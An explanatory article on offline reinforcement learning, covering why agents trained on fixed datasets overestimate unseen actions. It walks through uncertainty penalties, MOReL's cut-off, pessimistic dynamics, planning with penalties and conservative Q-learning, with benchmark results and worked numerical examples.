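# Uncertainty penalties and related methods that keep an agent within the data it was trained on

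## Why does an agent fail outside the data it learned from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes a series of decisions, learns to collect as much reward as it can. Ordinarily it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, without further trial and error. This is most attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, since hospitals hold many treatment histories but letting a half-trained program treat patients would be unacceptable.

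Agents that learn from a fixed dataset often do badly, sometimes much worse than whoever produced the data. No dataset covers everything, and the agent's estimates are poor where data is sparse. These errors become serious because optimization tends to lead the agent to choose actions whose results it overestimates. Uncertainty penalties and related methods are meant to prevent this.

### Basic terms

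At each step the environment is in some state, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or the joint angles and speeds of a robot. The agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness, and returns a number called the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward that arrives t steps later multiplied by gamma^t. Gamma, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

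The designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, but not how. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats this as the central idea of the field. Because the agent is free to choose how, it can settle on behaviour that appears nowhere in its data.

Most of the algorithms in question learn Q-values. A Q-value is the estimated return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values needs little else, because it can simply take the action with the highest one. To learn them, the algorithm goes through recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate towards a target:

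Q(s, a) ← r + gamma × Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in the next state, s′. The target contains another Q-value, which is itself an estimate. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, a′ is whichever action has the highest Q-value in s′. In actor-critic methods, a separate network (the actor) learns to produce actions that the Q-network (the critic) rates highly. Both kinds of algorithm therefore maximize over estimates at every update.

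In offline learning, the behaviour policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the dataset. The support is the set of states and actions that the dataset covers. Anything outside the support, or in a part of it with very little data, is out-of-distribution. An offline agent can beat the behaviour policy only by acting differently from it in some states. Levine and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with standard machine learning, which assumes that a system will face the same kind of data it trained on.

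Some algorithms first fit a dynamics model, also called a world model, to the dataset. This model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent can then practise inside the model, and each sequence of simulated steps is called a rollout. Algorithms that don't use such a model are called model-free.

### How choosing the maximum collects errors

Suppose a state has ten actions that nobody has tried, each with a true value of 0. The agent's estimates of these values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and the largest of ten such estimates averages about 1.54. On average, the agent therefore overestimates the value of the action it takes by about 1.54.

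With a hundred untried actions, the expected disappointment rises to about 2.5. Better data reduce it, and if the standard error were 0.1, the best of the ten would look worth only 0.15. If there is also an eleventh action that the dataset covers thoroughly, with a true value of 1 and an estimate of exactly 1, then at the original standard error at least one of the ten untried actions will look better than it in about 82% of cases. The agent will then choose an action worth nothing over the well-covered one.

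Bootstrapping then carries the error into later updates. In an environment where every reward is 0, every Q-value should be 0. But if the maximization adds an overestimate of 1 to the target at each update, and the discount factor is 0.99, the Q-value is 1 after one update, 1 + 0.99 after two, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² after three. It reaches about 63 after a hundred updates and approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

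A constant error can inflate Q-values only up to a limit, but an error that grows with the estimate may inflate them without limit. Suppose each update overstates the next state's Q-value by 2%. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update then multiplies the estimate by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01, so the estimate doubles roughly every 70 updates. Something similar happens in real networks. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes Q-values that often rise without bound during offline training while performance collapses.

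An agent that learns online corrects an overestimated action by trying it, receiving no reward, and lowering the estimate. Overestimation can even help the agent by encouraging it to explore. An agent that learns offline cannot try the action, so it never gets the observation that would correct the estimate.

### Extrapolation error

An agent can fail outside its data because its Q-values for untried actions are wrong, its policy exploits errors in a dynamics model, or small model errors compound along a rollout.

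In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term "extrapolation error" for wrong Q-values for untried actions. They trace it to several causes. The dataset may contain nothing near the action. In a random environment, it may contain too few examples to estimate how likely each next state is. Even with enough data, training weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so the fit can be poor for the actions the new policy prefers.

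Their demonstration used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that normally gathers its own data. They trained it offline in three settings:

- **Final buffer.** One DDPG agent trained for a million steps, with heavy random noise on its actions for the sake of variety, and a fresh agent then learned from everything it had recorded.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing dataset, but only one of them acted in the environment.
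- **Imitation.** A trained expert supplied a million steps, and a fresh agent learned from those.

They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and tested the agents every 5,000 steps. In all three settings the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent setting is the most informative because both agents had the same algorithm and the same data, but only one could act on its own mistakes. In the imitation setting all the data came from an expert, yet the learner quickly drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, because it overrated them.

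The problem can also occur without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues give another example with two states and two actions. The best behaviour is to take action 1 in the first state, which earns a reward of 1, then action 0 in the second state, which earns nothing and leads back to the first. The dataset contains one example of the best action in each state. An older method estimates an action's value in any state by averaging over the recorded examples of that action. With only one example of each action and a gamma of 0.99, it gives action 1 a value of about 50.25 in both states and action 0 a value of about 49.75. The agent therefore picks action 1 in both states, which is wrong in the second state, where action 1 earns nothing.

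More data of the same kind does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a simulated running robot in which an offline actor-critic agent's return first improves and then falls sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause is not ordinary overfitting. Agents that choose from a small set of discrete actions had similar trouble. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on Atari games, the existing algorithms did worse offline than the behaviour policy, and that the algorithms with stable value estimates performed best.

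An agent is less likely to fail when its dataset covers more of the problem. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, plain DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 random steps, because random actions cover most of such small problems. Levine and colleagues also cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with no special protection, though further practice improved it considerably. Learning from a fixed dataset can therefore work, but it fails when the policy favors actions that the dataset covers poorly.

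### Errors in a learned model

A dynamics model lets the agent try actions that were not recorded, but the model's predictions for those actions can be wrong. If it wrongly predicts high rewards in some situations, a policy optimized in the model will tend to seek them out. Researchers call this model exploitation. For example, a model of a walking robot that has seen few falls might predict that the robot can keep gaining speed by leaning further and further forward. The ten-action example shows the same problem, except that the errors there are in Q-values rather than in predicted states and rewards. Either kind of error can occur without the other. For instance, Q-values can explode even when every simulated reward is accurate.

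Errors compound even without an optimizer. In a rollout, the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. A slightly wrong prediction puts the simulated system in a state the real system would not have reached. The model may have no data there, so its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Levine and colleagues show how fast such drift can grow, though their result concerns imitation and not dynamics models. A policy learns to copy the correct action in every recorded state and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy can instead learn the correct actions for the states it visits itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For example, suppose a policy errs 1% of the time on familiar states, and its first error leads to unfamiliar states where it errs at every step. Over 100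 steps it will make about 37 mistakes on average, compared with one if it recovered after each error.

In the standard procedure, as Sims and colleagues describe it, the agent starts each rollout from a recorded state and simulates only a limited number of steps. This keeps the accumulated error down, but rollouts then reach some states only at their last step.

### Uncertainty and ensembles

An agent could avoid these errors by detecting where its estimates are unreliable, which requires distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as the roll of a fair die, and remains however much data the agent has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data is added, so it is the kind that indicates the agent has left the support of its training data.

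A model's ignorance is commonly estimated with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same data, starting from different random weights and often seeing the data in a different order. The models' predictions end up close together where data are plentiful, because the models have to fit the same observations, but can differ where data are thin. The spread among the predictions, called ensemble disagreement, therefore serves as a measure of ignorance. A good ensemble would show no disagreement about a fair die, since every member would give each face a one in six chance.

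Disagreement among an ensemble's models is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because models with the same design can share the same mistake. In an early test, Fujimoto and colleagues used ensembles of four and ten Q-networks and trained a policy on expert Hopper data to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. The value estimates became stable, but the policy did not stay with the expert's actions, and its performance suffered.

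Methods that try to keep an agent within its data fall into four families. An uncertainty penalty reduces the reward or value in proportion to estimated uncertainty. Cautious value estimates, often called conservative or pessimistic, deliberately set Q-values low where data are thin. A policy constraint limits how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy. A trust region limits how far one update can move a policy from its previous version.

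### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets released with simulators. The agent learns from the dataset alone, and the simulator then scores the result. The tasks include mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving, but the most important here are three simulated robots that have to move forward: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. Each robot has several datasets of different quality.

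| Dataset | Where the data come from | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped partway | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training, up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy | 2 million |

Some papers call the medium-replay data "mixed", a name that Fu and colleagues use for one of their kitchen datasets. Fu and colleagues included mixtures because they expected that methods which keep the agent close to past behaviour might fail when part of that behaviour was poor.

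Scores are on a common scale, computed as 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). An agent that acts at random gets about 0, and one that matches the reference expert gets 100. For these robots, the expert is a fully trained actor-critic agent. Scores can exceed 100.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but that its original datasets depend on versions of simulation software that nobody maintains. They regenerated the maze, hand and kitchen data on current software, and built new datasets for the moving robots with stronger experts. The new experts' return is 1.34 times that of D4RL's reference expert on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, so a score of 100 on the new data means a better agent than a score of 100 on D4RL.

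## How does an uncertainty penalty on a learned model work?

An agent that practises inside a learned dynamics model tends to end up in situations where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. An uncertainty penalty makes those situations less attractive. At each simulated step, the algorithm estimates how unreliable the model's prediction is and subtracts a proportional amount from the reward:

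penalized reward = predicted reward − lambda × u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the estimated uncertainty about what happens when the agent takes action a in state s, and lambda is a number the designer chooses. If lambda is 0, the agent treats every prediction as correct. The larger lambda is, the more predicted reward the agent gives up to stay where predictions are reliable.

Reversing the sign of the penalty makes the agent seek uncertainty instead of avoiding it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an algorithm called Plan2Explore that does this by adding ensemble disagreement to the reward. This makes sense for an agent that can still collect data in the states where its model is most uncertain, but an offline agent can't, so it has to avoid them.

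### MOPO step by step

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned this idea into a complete algorithm. They built it on MBPO, an older method that trains a policy on short rollouts in a learned model, and the penalty is their main addition. MOPO works as follows:

1. Train seven neural networks separately on the recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, so its output includes a variance as well as a best guess. Keep the five networks with the smallest errors on 1,000 transitions held back from training.
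2. Pick a recorded state at random and start a rollout there. At each step, the current policy chooses an action, and a randomly chosen network supplies the next state and the reward. Stop after a few steps. On the D4RL datasets, Yu and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps.
3. At each of those steps, calculate u, subtract lambda × u from the reward, and store the transition with the reduced reward.
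4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on batches in which 5% of the transitions are real and 95% are simulated. Then return to step 2 with the new policy.

The networks stay fixed after step 1, because no new data arrive that could correct them.

Since the penalty is part of the reward, it also enters the Q-values, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states and actions. Even an action with a perfectly predictable result loses value if it leads to uncertain states a few steps later. Suppose lambda × u is 0.3 wherever the model is unreliable and 0 everywhere else. One unreliable step then lowers the agent's return by 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the unreliable region forever lowers it by 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. The agent can therefore cross a short stretch of unfamiliar states if the reward beyond it is large enough, but it needs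 a much larger reward to remain there.

Yu and colleagues wanted the agent to be able to leave its data. They argued that a policy held close to past behaviour is of limited use when that behaviour was poor or served a different purpose. To test this, they took data from a HalfCheetah robot learning to run and recalculated the rewards to include jumping. Under the new rewards, the best recorded attempt had a return of 1,809, and MOPO's policy averaged 4,017. They also took data from a four-legged "ant" learning to run straight ahead and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO reached 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded attempt.

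This ability has limits. When Yu and colleagues increased the angle to 60 degrees, MOPO averaged 841, well below the best recorded attempt at 1,954, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. The penalty discourages the agent from acting on bad predictions, but it doesn't make the predictions better. On D4RL, MOPO beat the model-free methods of its day on the medium-replay datasets but lost to them on the medium ones.

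### What u measures

In MOPO, u is the largest variance that any of the five networks in the ensemble predicts, though descriptions of MOPO often call it "ensemble disagreement". Each network outputs a covariance matrix, its prediction of how widely the next state and reward will vary. MOPO reduces each matrix to a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and u is the largest of these five numbers. Disagreement is the distance between the networks' mean predictions. If all five networks predicted the same mean but one predicted a very large variance, disagreement would be zero and u would be large.

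The paper's formula for u uses the covariance, although the paper calls u a standard deviation. The penalty therefore grows with the square of the predicted spread, so an outcome with twice the spread gets four times the penalty.

Predicted variance seems a strange choice of penalty, because a well-fitted network's variance measures randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas the penalty is most needed where data are missing (epistemic uncertainty). Yu and colleagues hoped that taking the maximum variance over an ensemble of models would capture both. They also tried using disagreement between the models as the penalty, and using no penalty. The table shows raw returns, not D4RL scores, averaged over six random seeds.

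| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

Yu and colleagues concluded that both penalties did significantly better than none. Their table clearly supports this only for the jumping robot and the ant, where the agent had to go beyond its data. On HalfCheetah medium-replay the penalty did not change the average, and on Walker2d the gain was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. In the tasks that needed a penalty, which one they used mattered much less than whether they used one.

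Yu and colleagues also prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, a suitable lambda makes the penalized return a lower bound on the real return. They acknowledge that their own u isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. They tuned lambda by hand, mostly choosing values between 1 and 5.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the same trade-off with a MOPO-style penalty on a learned model of a different robot, the four-legged ANYmal-D. Without a penalty, the policy collected more reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. A larger lambda lowered that reward and brought it closer to what the policy earned in a physics simulator.

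### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent has to choose between three actions and has an ensemble of five models. Each model predicts a total reward for each action:

| Action | Predictions of the five models | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.141 |
| C | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.283 |

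The models' predictions are close together for A, which might be an action that appears often in the dataset, further apart for B, and furthest apart for C. For simplicity, the penalty here is the standard deviation of the five predictions, which measures the models' disagreement. MOPO uses a different penalty.

Without a penalty the agent takes C, because C has the highest mean. The penalized values of B and C are equal when 0.9 − 0.283 × lambda = 0.8 − 0.141 × lambda, which gives a lambda of about 0.71. The same calculation for A and B gives about 2.2. The agent therefore takes C if lambda is below 0.71, B if it is between 0.71 and 2.2, and A if it is above 2.2.

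| Lambda | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.76 | C |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 | B |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.33 | B |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.05 | A |

The five predictions don't determine the right lambda. If C's true value is 0.9, any lambda above 0.71 makes the agent lose reward. If C's true value is −5 and all five models are wrong about it, a lambda of 0.5 leads the agent to choose C and get −5. The right lambda also depends on the size of u relative to the rewards. Measuring the rewards in cents instead of dollars would multiply the means and standard deviations here by the same factor, so the agent's choice would stay the same. But MOPO's u mostly measures uncertainty about states, such as joint angles and speeds, so changing the units of the reward would require a new lambda.

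### MOReL's cut-off

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. The method trains an ensemble of four networks and, for any state and action, measures the largest distance between two networks' predictions of the next state. If this distance is at or below the threshold, the action counts as known, and the simulation continues with the full reward. Otherwise, the action counts as unknown, and the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −kappa at every step.

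With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching HALT is worth −100 × kappa. In their theoretical analysis, Kidambi and colleagues set kappa to the largest absolute reward the environment can give, so entering HALT is as bad as receiving the worst possible reward forever. An algorithm can get the same effect by ending the episode and applying the full penalty at once.

In the three-action example, the largest gap between two predictions is 0.02 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent rules out C and takes B, which it values at its full mean of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.3, only A remains.

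MOReL does not penalize an action whose uncertainty is just below the threshold, but it rules out one just above it, however high the predicted reward. MOPO lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states if the reward justifies it, which Yu and colleagues considered a possible advantage of their gradual penalty. The advantage of MOReL's threshold is that no predicted reward, however inflated, can make an unknown action attractive. With a gradual penalty, an error that inflates the predicted reward by 100 outweighs a penalty of 5.

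Kidambi and colleagues tested what HALT contributes by training policies with and without it on four simulated robots, using data from a partly trained policy. Without HALT, the policies often did as well as the best model-free offline methods, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah their returns dropped quickly after a few hundred updates. The researchers took this as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. With HALT, returns rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never went far above the return in the real environment. The simulated return can therefore be used as a rough lower estimate of the real one.

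MOReL can also rule out actions that the model predicts well. Kidambi and colleagues point out that its detector flags any action for which it can't establish that the model is accurate.

Other algorithms use uncertainty to decide which simulated data the agent learns from, without changing the reward:

- *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a method that stops each rollout once uncertainty reaches a threshold. Its ensembles have 5, 20 or 100 models.
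- Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IPD*, generate better versions of weak recorded sequences in the model, and keep only those whose uncertainty is below a threshold.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, work on teams of cooperating agents. They still describe the reward penalty as a common approach, but their own method samples simulated transitions more often when the predictions are more certain. They replace the ensemble with one extra network and measure how far two different ways of predicting the next state diverge, which takes much less computation.

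### Changing the dynamics instead of the reward

A reward penalty treats uncertainty about the next state as if it were a low reward. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, object that the two are different. Models may disagree about the next state even when all the states they predict lead to similar futures, and then the disagreement gives the agent no reason to avoid the action.

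Suppose a robot pushes a door, and one of its models predicts that the door will open 60 degrees while another predicts 80. The robot can walk through in either case. At the top of a staircase, the models' predictions of where the robot's foot will land might differ by a similar amount, but in one of them the robot falls. A penalty based on the distance between the predicted states would be about the same in both situations, even though only the second is dangerous.

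In the three-action example, the agent takes A when lambda is above 2.2, even though every model in the ensemble predicts a higher reward for B. The lowest prediction for B is 0.6, and the highest for A is 0.51.

Guo and colleagues leave the reward alone and make the simulated dynamics pessimistic. They start with a belief over possible dynamics, which can be as simple as an ensemble whose members all count as equally likely. Whenever the algorithm evaluates an action, it does the following:

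1. Draw N candidate dynamics from the belief.
2. For each candidate, calculate the value that the policy can expect from the next state onwards.
3. Put these values in order and use the k-th lowest to update the Q-value.

If N and k are both 1, this is ordinary training in a randomly chosen model. Raising N makes the agent more cautious, and raising k makes it less cautious. The robot now gets almost no penalty at the door, because all the candidates lead to similar values. On the staircase, the candidate in which the robot falls has the lowest value, and a cautious setting will often select that candidate.

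Suppose the five predictions in the example are the values that five equally likely models imply, and k is 1. With N = 1 or N = 2, the agent takes C. With N = 3, B has a value of 0.68 and C has 0.66, so the agent takes B, as it does for every larger N. The agent never takes A, for any N and k, because B has a higher value than A under every model. Guo and colleagues report that their method clearly beat the previous best results on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets, without separate tuning for each task.

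This is an improvement only if the belief includes something close to the truth. Taking A looks like a mistake if one of the five models must be right. But wide disagreement about B may also mean that all five models are unreliable there, in which case B's real value could be far below 0.6. Unlike choosing among the ensemble's own predictions, a penalty that grows without limit protects against this.

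RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, trains the model itself to be pessimistic. It first fits the dynamics model to the data as usual. It then alternates between improving the policy in the model and adjusting the model so that the policy does worse, while a second training term keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions. This term prevents the model from changing much where there are many recorded transitions, but where there are few or none, the adjustments can make the model predict bad outcomes, so the policy learns to avoid those regions. RAMBO therefore needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. Its designer still has to decide how strongly to weight the pessimistic adjustment against the fit to the data, which raises the same difficulty as choosing lambda.

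### Planning at decision time

The methods described so far use the model to train a policy, and the agent then acts without the model. An agent can also keep the model and use it to plan each action, which is called model predictive control. At each step, the agent simulates many candidate sequences of actions from its current state, scores them, executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Because every new plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors build up only over the length of a single plan.

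The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the cross-entropy method (CEM), a common way to search for good action sequences. The planner samples random sequences and simulates each one. It keeps the best few, fits a normal distribution to them, samples new sequences from that distribution, and repeats. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) explains a related method, MPPI, which moves the current plan towards the better samples, giving more weight to those with better scores. Many planners simulate only a short way ahead, then add a Q-value for the last simulated state to account for everything after it. Planning takes a lot of computation each time the agent acts. In the experiments in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), CEM and MPPI each ran 9,000 simulations per decision.

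When the planner scores candidate sequences, it can subtract lambda × u at every simulated step and choose the sequence with the highest penalized total, or it can discard any sequence whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *WOMBET* (2026) subtracts a penalty of the same form as MOPO's. Its proof that the penalized total is a lower bound on the real return again assumes that u is at least as large as the model's error. Qin and colleagues use a threshold to filter the sequences that their planner generates as training data.

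*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes an offline planner that penalizes variation in the models' predicted returns instead of in their predictions of individual states. If the models differ on how far a door will open but predict similar total rewards, this penalty is close to zero, which partly answers Guo and colleagues' objection.

The Q-value at the end of a simulated sequence needs its own penalty, because the sequence may end in a state where the Q-value is unreliable. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) estimates that value with several Q-networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement. The multiple increases when disagreement is high compared with recent levels. The paper describes disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty and does not claim that it measures the actual error.

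Early planners of this kind had no explicit penalty. PETS, which Chua, Calandra, McAllister and Levine published in 2018, simulated each candidate action sequence several times with different members of an ensemble and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's error, but a sequence on which the models disagree widely scores as well as one with the same average on which they agree. PETS could tolerate this because it kept collecting data and refitting its models. MBOP, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold published in 2020, adapted planning to a fixed dataset. It trained a policy to imitate the recorded behaviour and built candidate sequences by adding noise to that policy's actions, so it searched mostly among actions similar to those in the data.

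Many planners from 2025 and 2026 use latent world models, which compress each observation, usually a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent state and predict how that state will change. To reach a goal, the planner encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the goal's. PLDM (2025) and LeWorldModel (2026) both search with CEM. *VPFlow* (2026) criticizes this kind of search for trying actions unlike those in the data. Its planner uses a policy that turns random noise into actions resembling the recorded ones, and searches for the best noise. Like MBOP, it restricts the candidate actions without changing how they are scored.

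A related problem arises in planners that continue to collect data. These planners learn Q-values from their own actions but use those values to evaluate a separate learned policy, which may prefer actions the planner rarely tries. Serra-Gomez and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between the policy and the planner's choices. A moderate penalty worked better than none and better than making the policy copy the planner.

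### Why a stronger search needs a better penalty

A planner that searches more thoroughly finds better sequences of actions, but also more of the model's errors. In the earlier example of untried actions, the largest of a hundred random errors averaged about 2.5 standard deviations. With 9,000 independent candidates, the average is about 3.8. CEM can lead to even larger errors because it samples new candidates close to those that scored well, including those that scored well by mistake.

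A penalty that works well enough in a small search may fail in a large one. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand has a greatly inflated score that the penalty doesn't catch. The chance that a search includes at least one such candidate is about 1% with ten candidates, about 26% with 300, and over 99.9% with 9,000. In the largest search, the planner will probably choose an inflated one because it has the best score.

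Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal shown in a picture. They used a published latent world model, DINO-WM, and CEM with 300 candidates per iteration. On each of 148 problems, they executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration. They then repeated the test with two penalties. The first penalizes disagreement among five predictors, as in MOPO's alternative version. The second, which they call a round-trip check, uses a small extra network to infer the action that would connect two successive predicted states, and penalizes a plan if its actions don't match.

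| Planner | Iterations | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 11 | 0.56 |
| CEM | 30 | 0.39 |
| CEM | 60 | 0.28 |
| CEM with disagreement penalty | 30 | 0.61 |
| CEM with round-trip check | 30 | 0.76 |
| CEM with round-trip check | 60 | 0.65 |

As the success rate fell, the model predicted increasingly good outcomes for the plans. At 30 iterations, CEM failed on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. The disagreement penalty more than reversed the fall in success rate, and the round-trip check did better still. But even with the round-trip check, doubling the number of iterations lowered the success rate from 0.76 to 0.65.

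Tian and colleagues also checked whether the planner was choosing candidates because of errors in their predicted costs. They executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared the predicted costs with the real ones. At iteration 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates also appeared in reality. By iteration 20 this had fallen to 44%, so most of the predicted difference was error. With the round-trip check, the figure at iteration 20 was still 80%.

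The errors came from the Wall dataset, whose images show the agent moving two units for each unit of action while the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned to underestimate how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, plain CEM solved 82% of the problems. The wrong positions probably explain why the disagreement penalty was weaker, since all five predictors could learn the same mistake from them. The extra network in the round-trip check learned from the recorded images, which show how far the agent really moved.

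Limiting each action to the range of the data was not enough either. It reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%. It made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, because the harmful plans there combined ordinary actions in ways that the model predicted badly.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner that improves its actions by following the gradient of the predicted score. In a simulated maze, up to 90 rounds of optimization mainly improved the predicted score and did little to improve the agent's results when it executed the plan.

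More search can also help. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that on Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of attempts with a small search and 67.4% with a large one. Tian and colleagues also found little damage on Push-T. Across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the previously solved problems in seven cases and on at most 8% in the other six. A longer search is risky where the model has errors that a planner can exploit, and Wall had a particularly large one.

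Frequent replanning also limits the damage. For Wall, Tian and colleagues followed the usual procedure, which stops each search after ten iterations and lets the agent plan again. By the second plan, plain CEM had solved 88% of the problems, and CEM with the round-trip check had solved 89%. But on the cube task, where the agent also planned twice, the check raised success from 70% to 81%.

A penalty can hurt performance when the search already finds good plans. On Push-T with one of the other world models, the round-trip check lowered success from 0.67 to 0.52. Before adding the check, Tian and colleagues recommend testing whether a planner needs it by executing the planner's plans after every iteration on about 50 problems. This is easy in a simulator, but an agent that has only a fixed dataset can't run the test without acting in the real environment.

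## How can value estimates be made cautious without a model?

Without a dynamics model there are no simulated rewards to penalize, so the designer has to build caution into the Q-values. In the target r + gamma × Q(s′, a′), the state s′ always comes from the data, but the policy chooses the action a′, which may not be in the data. The methods below either lower the Q-values of unseen actions or avoid using them.

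### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. Their method, CQL, needs about 20 extra lines of code. For a recorded state s, the most common version of the loss is:

alpha × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the recorded actions] + ½ × (Q(s, a) − target)²

The last term, the ordinary one, moves the Q-value of a recorded action towards its target. The term log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value over all possible actions. For Q-values of 1 and 2 it equals 2.31, while the ordinary maximum is 2. Minimizing it lowers the highest Q-values, whichever actions they belong to. The subtracted average raises the Q-values of recorded actions. The coefficient alpha sets the strength of both effects.

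Suppose a state has two possible actions, a recorded one with a Q-value of 1 and an unseen one with a Q-value of 2. The derivative of the logarithm of the summed exponentials with respect to an action's Q-value is that action's share of the sum, which is e²/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.73, for the unseen action and 0.27 for the recorded one. Subtracting the recorded action's Q-value changes its derivative to 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. Gradient descent therefore lowers the unseen action's Q-value and raises the recorded action's, each by 0.73 × alpha × the learning rate.

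The push is stronger when the unseen action has a higher Q-value. It would be 0.98 × alpha for a Q-value of 5, but only 0.05 × alpha for a Q-value of −2. CQL therefore acts mainly on the unseen actions that the agent would otherwise choose. The ordinary term limits how far the recorded action's Q-value can rise above its target, but the unseen action has no target to limit how far its Q-value can fall. If the algorithm stored each Q-value separately, the unseen action's Q-value would keep falling, though more and more slowly.

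CQL can also penalize good actions that are in the data. Suppose the dataset has two actions for a state, one with a true value of 1 that makes up 90% of the records and one with a true value of 2 that makes up 10%. The penalty's derivative with respect to each action's Q-value is alpha times the difference between the action's share of the exponentiated Q-values and its share of the data. If both Q-values are initially correct, the penalty pushes the better action's Q-value down by 0.63 × alpha and the worse action's up by the same amount. If the targets stay at 1 and 2, an alpha of 0.1 gives the better action a Q-value of about 1.49 and the worse one 1.06, so the agent still chooses the better action. With an alpha of 1, the Q-values settle at about 0.23 and 1.20, and the agent chooses the worse action.

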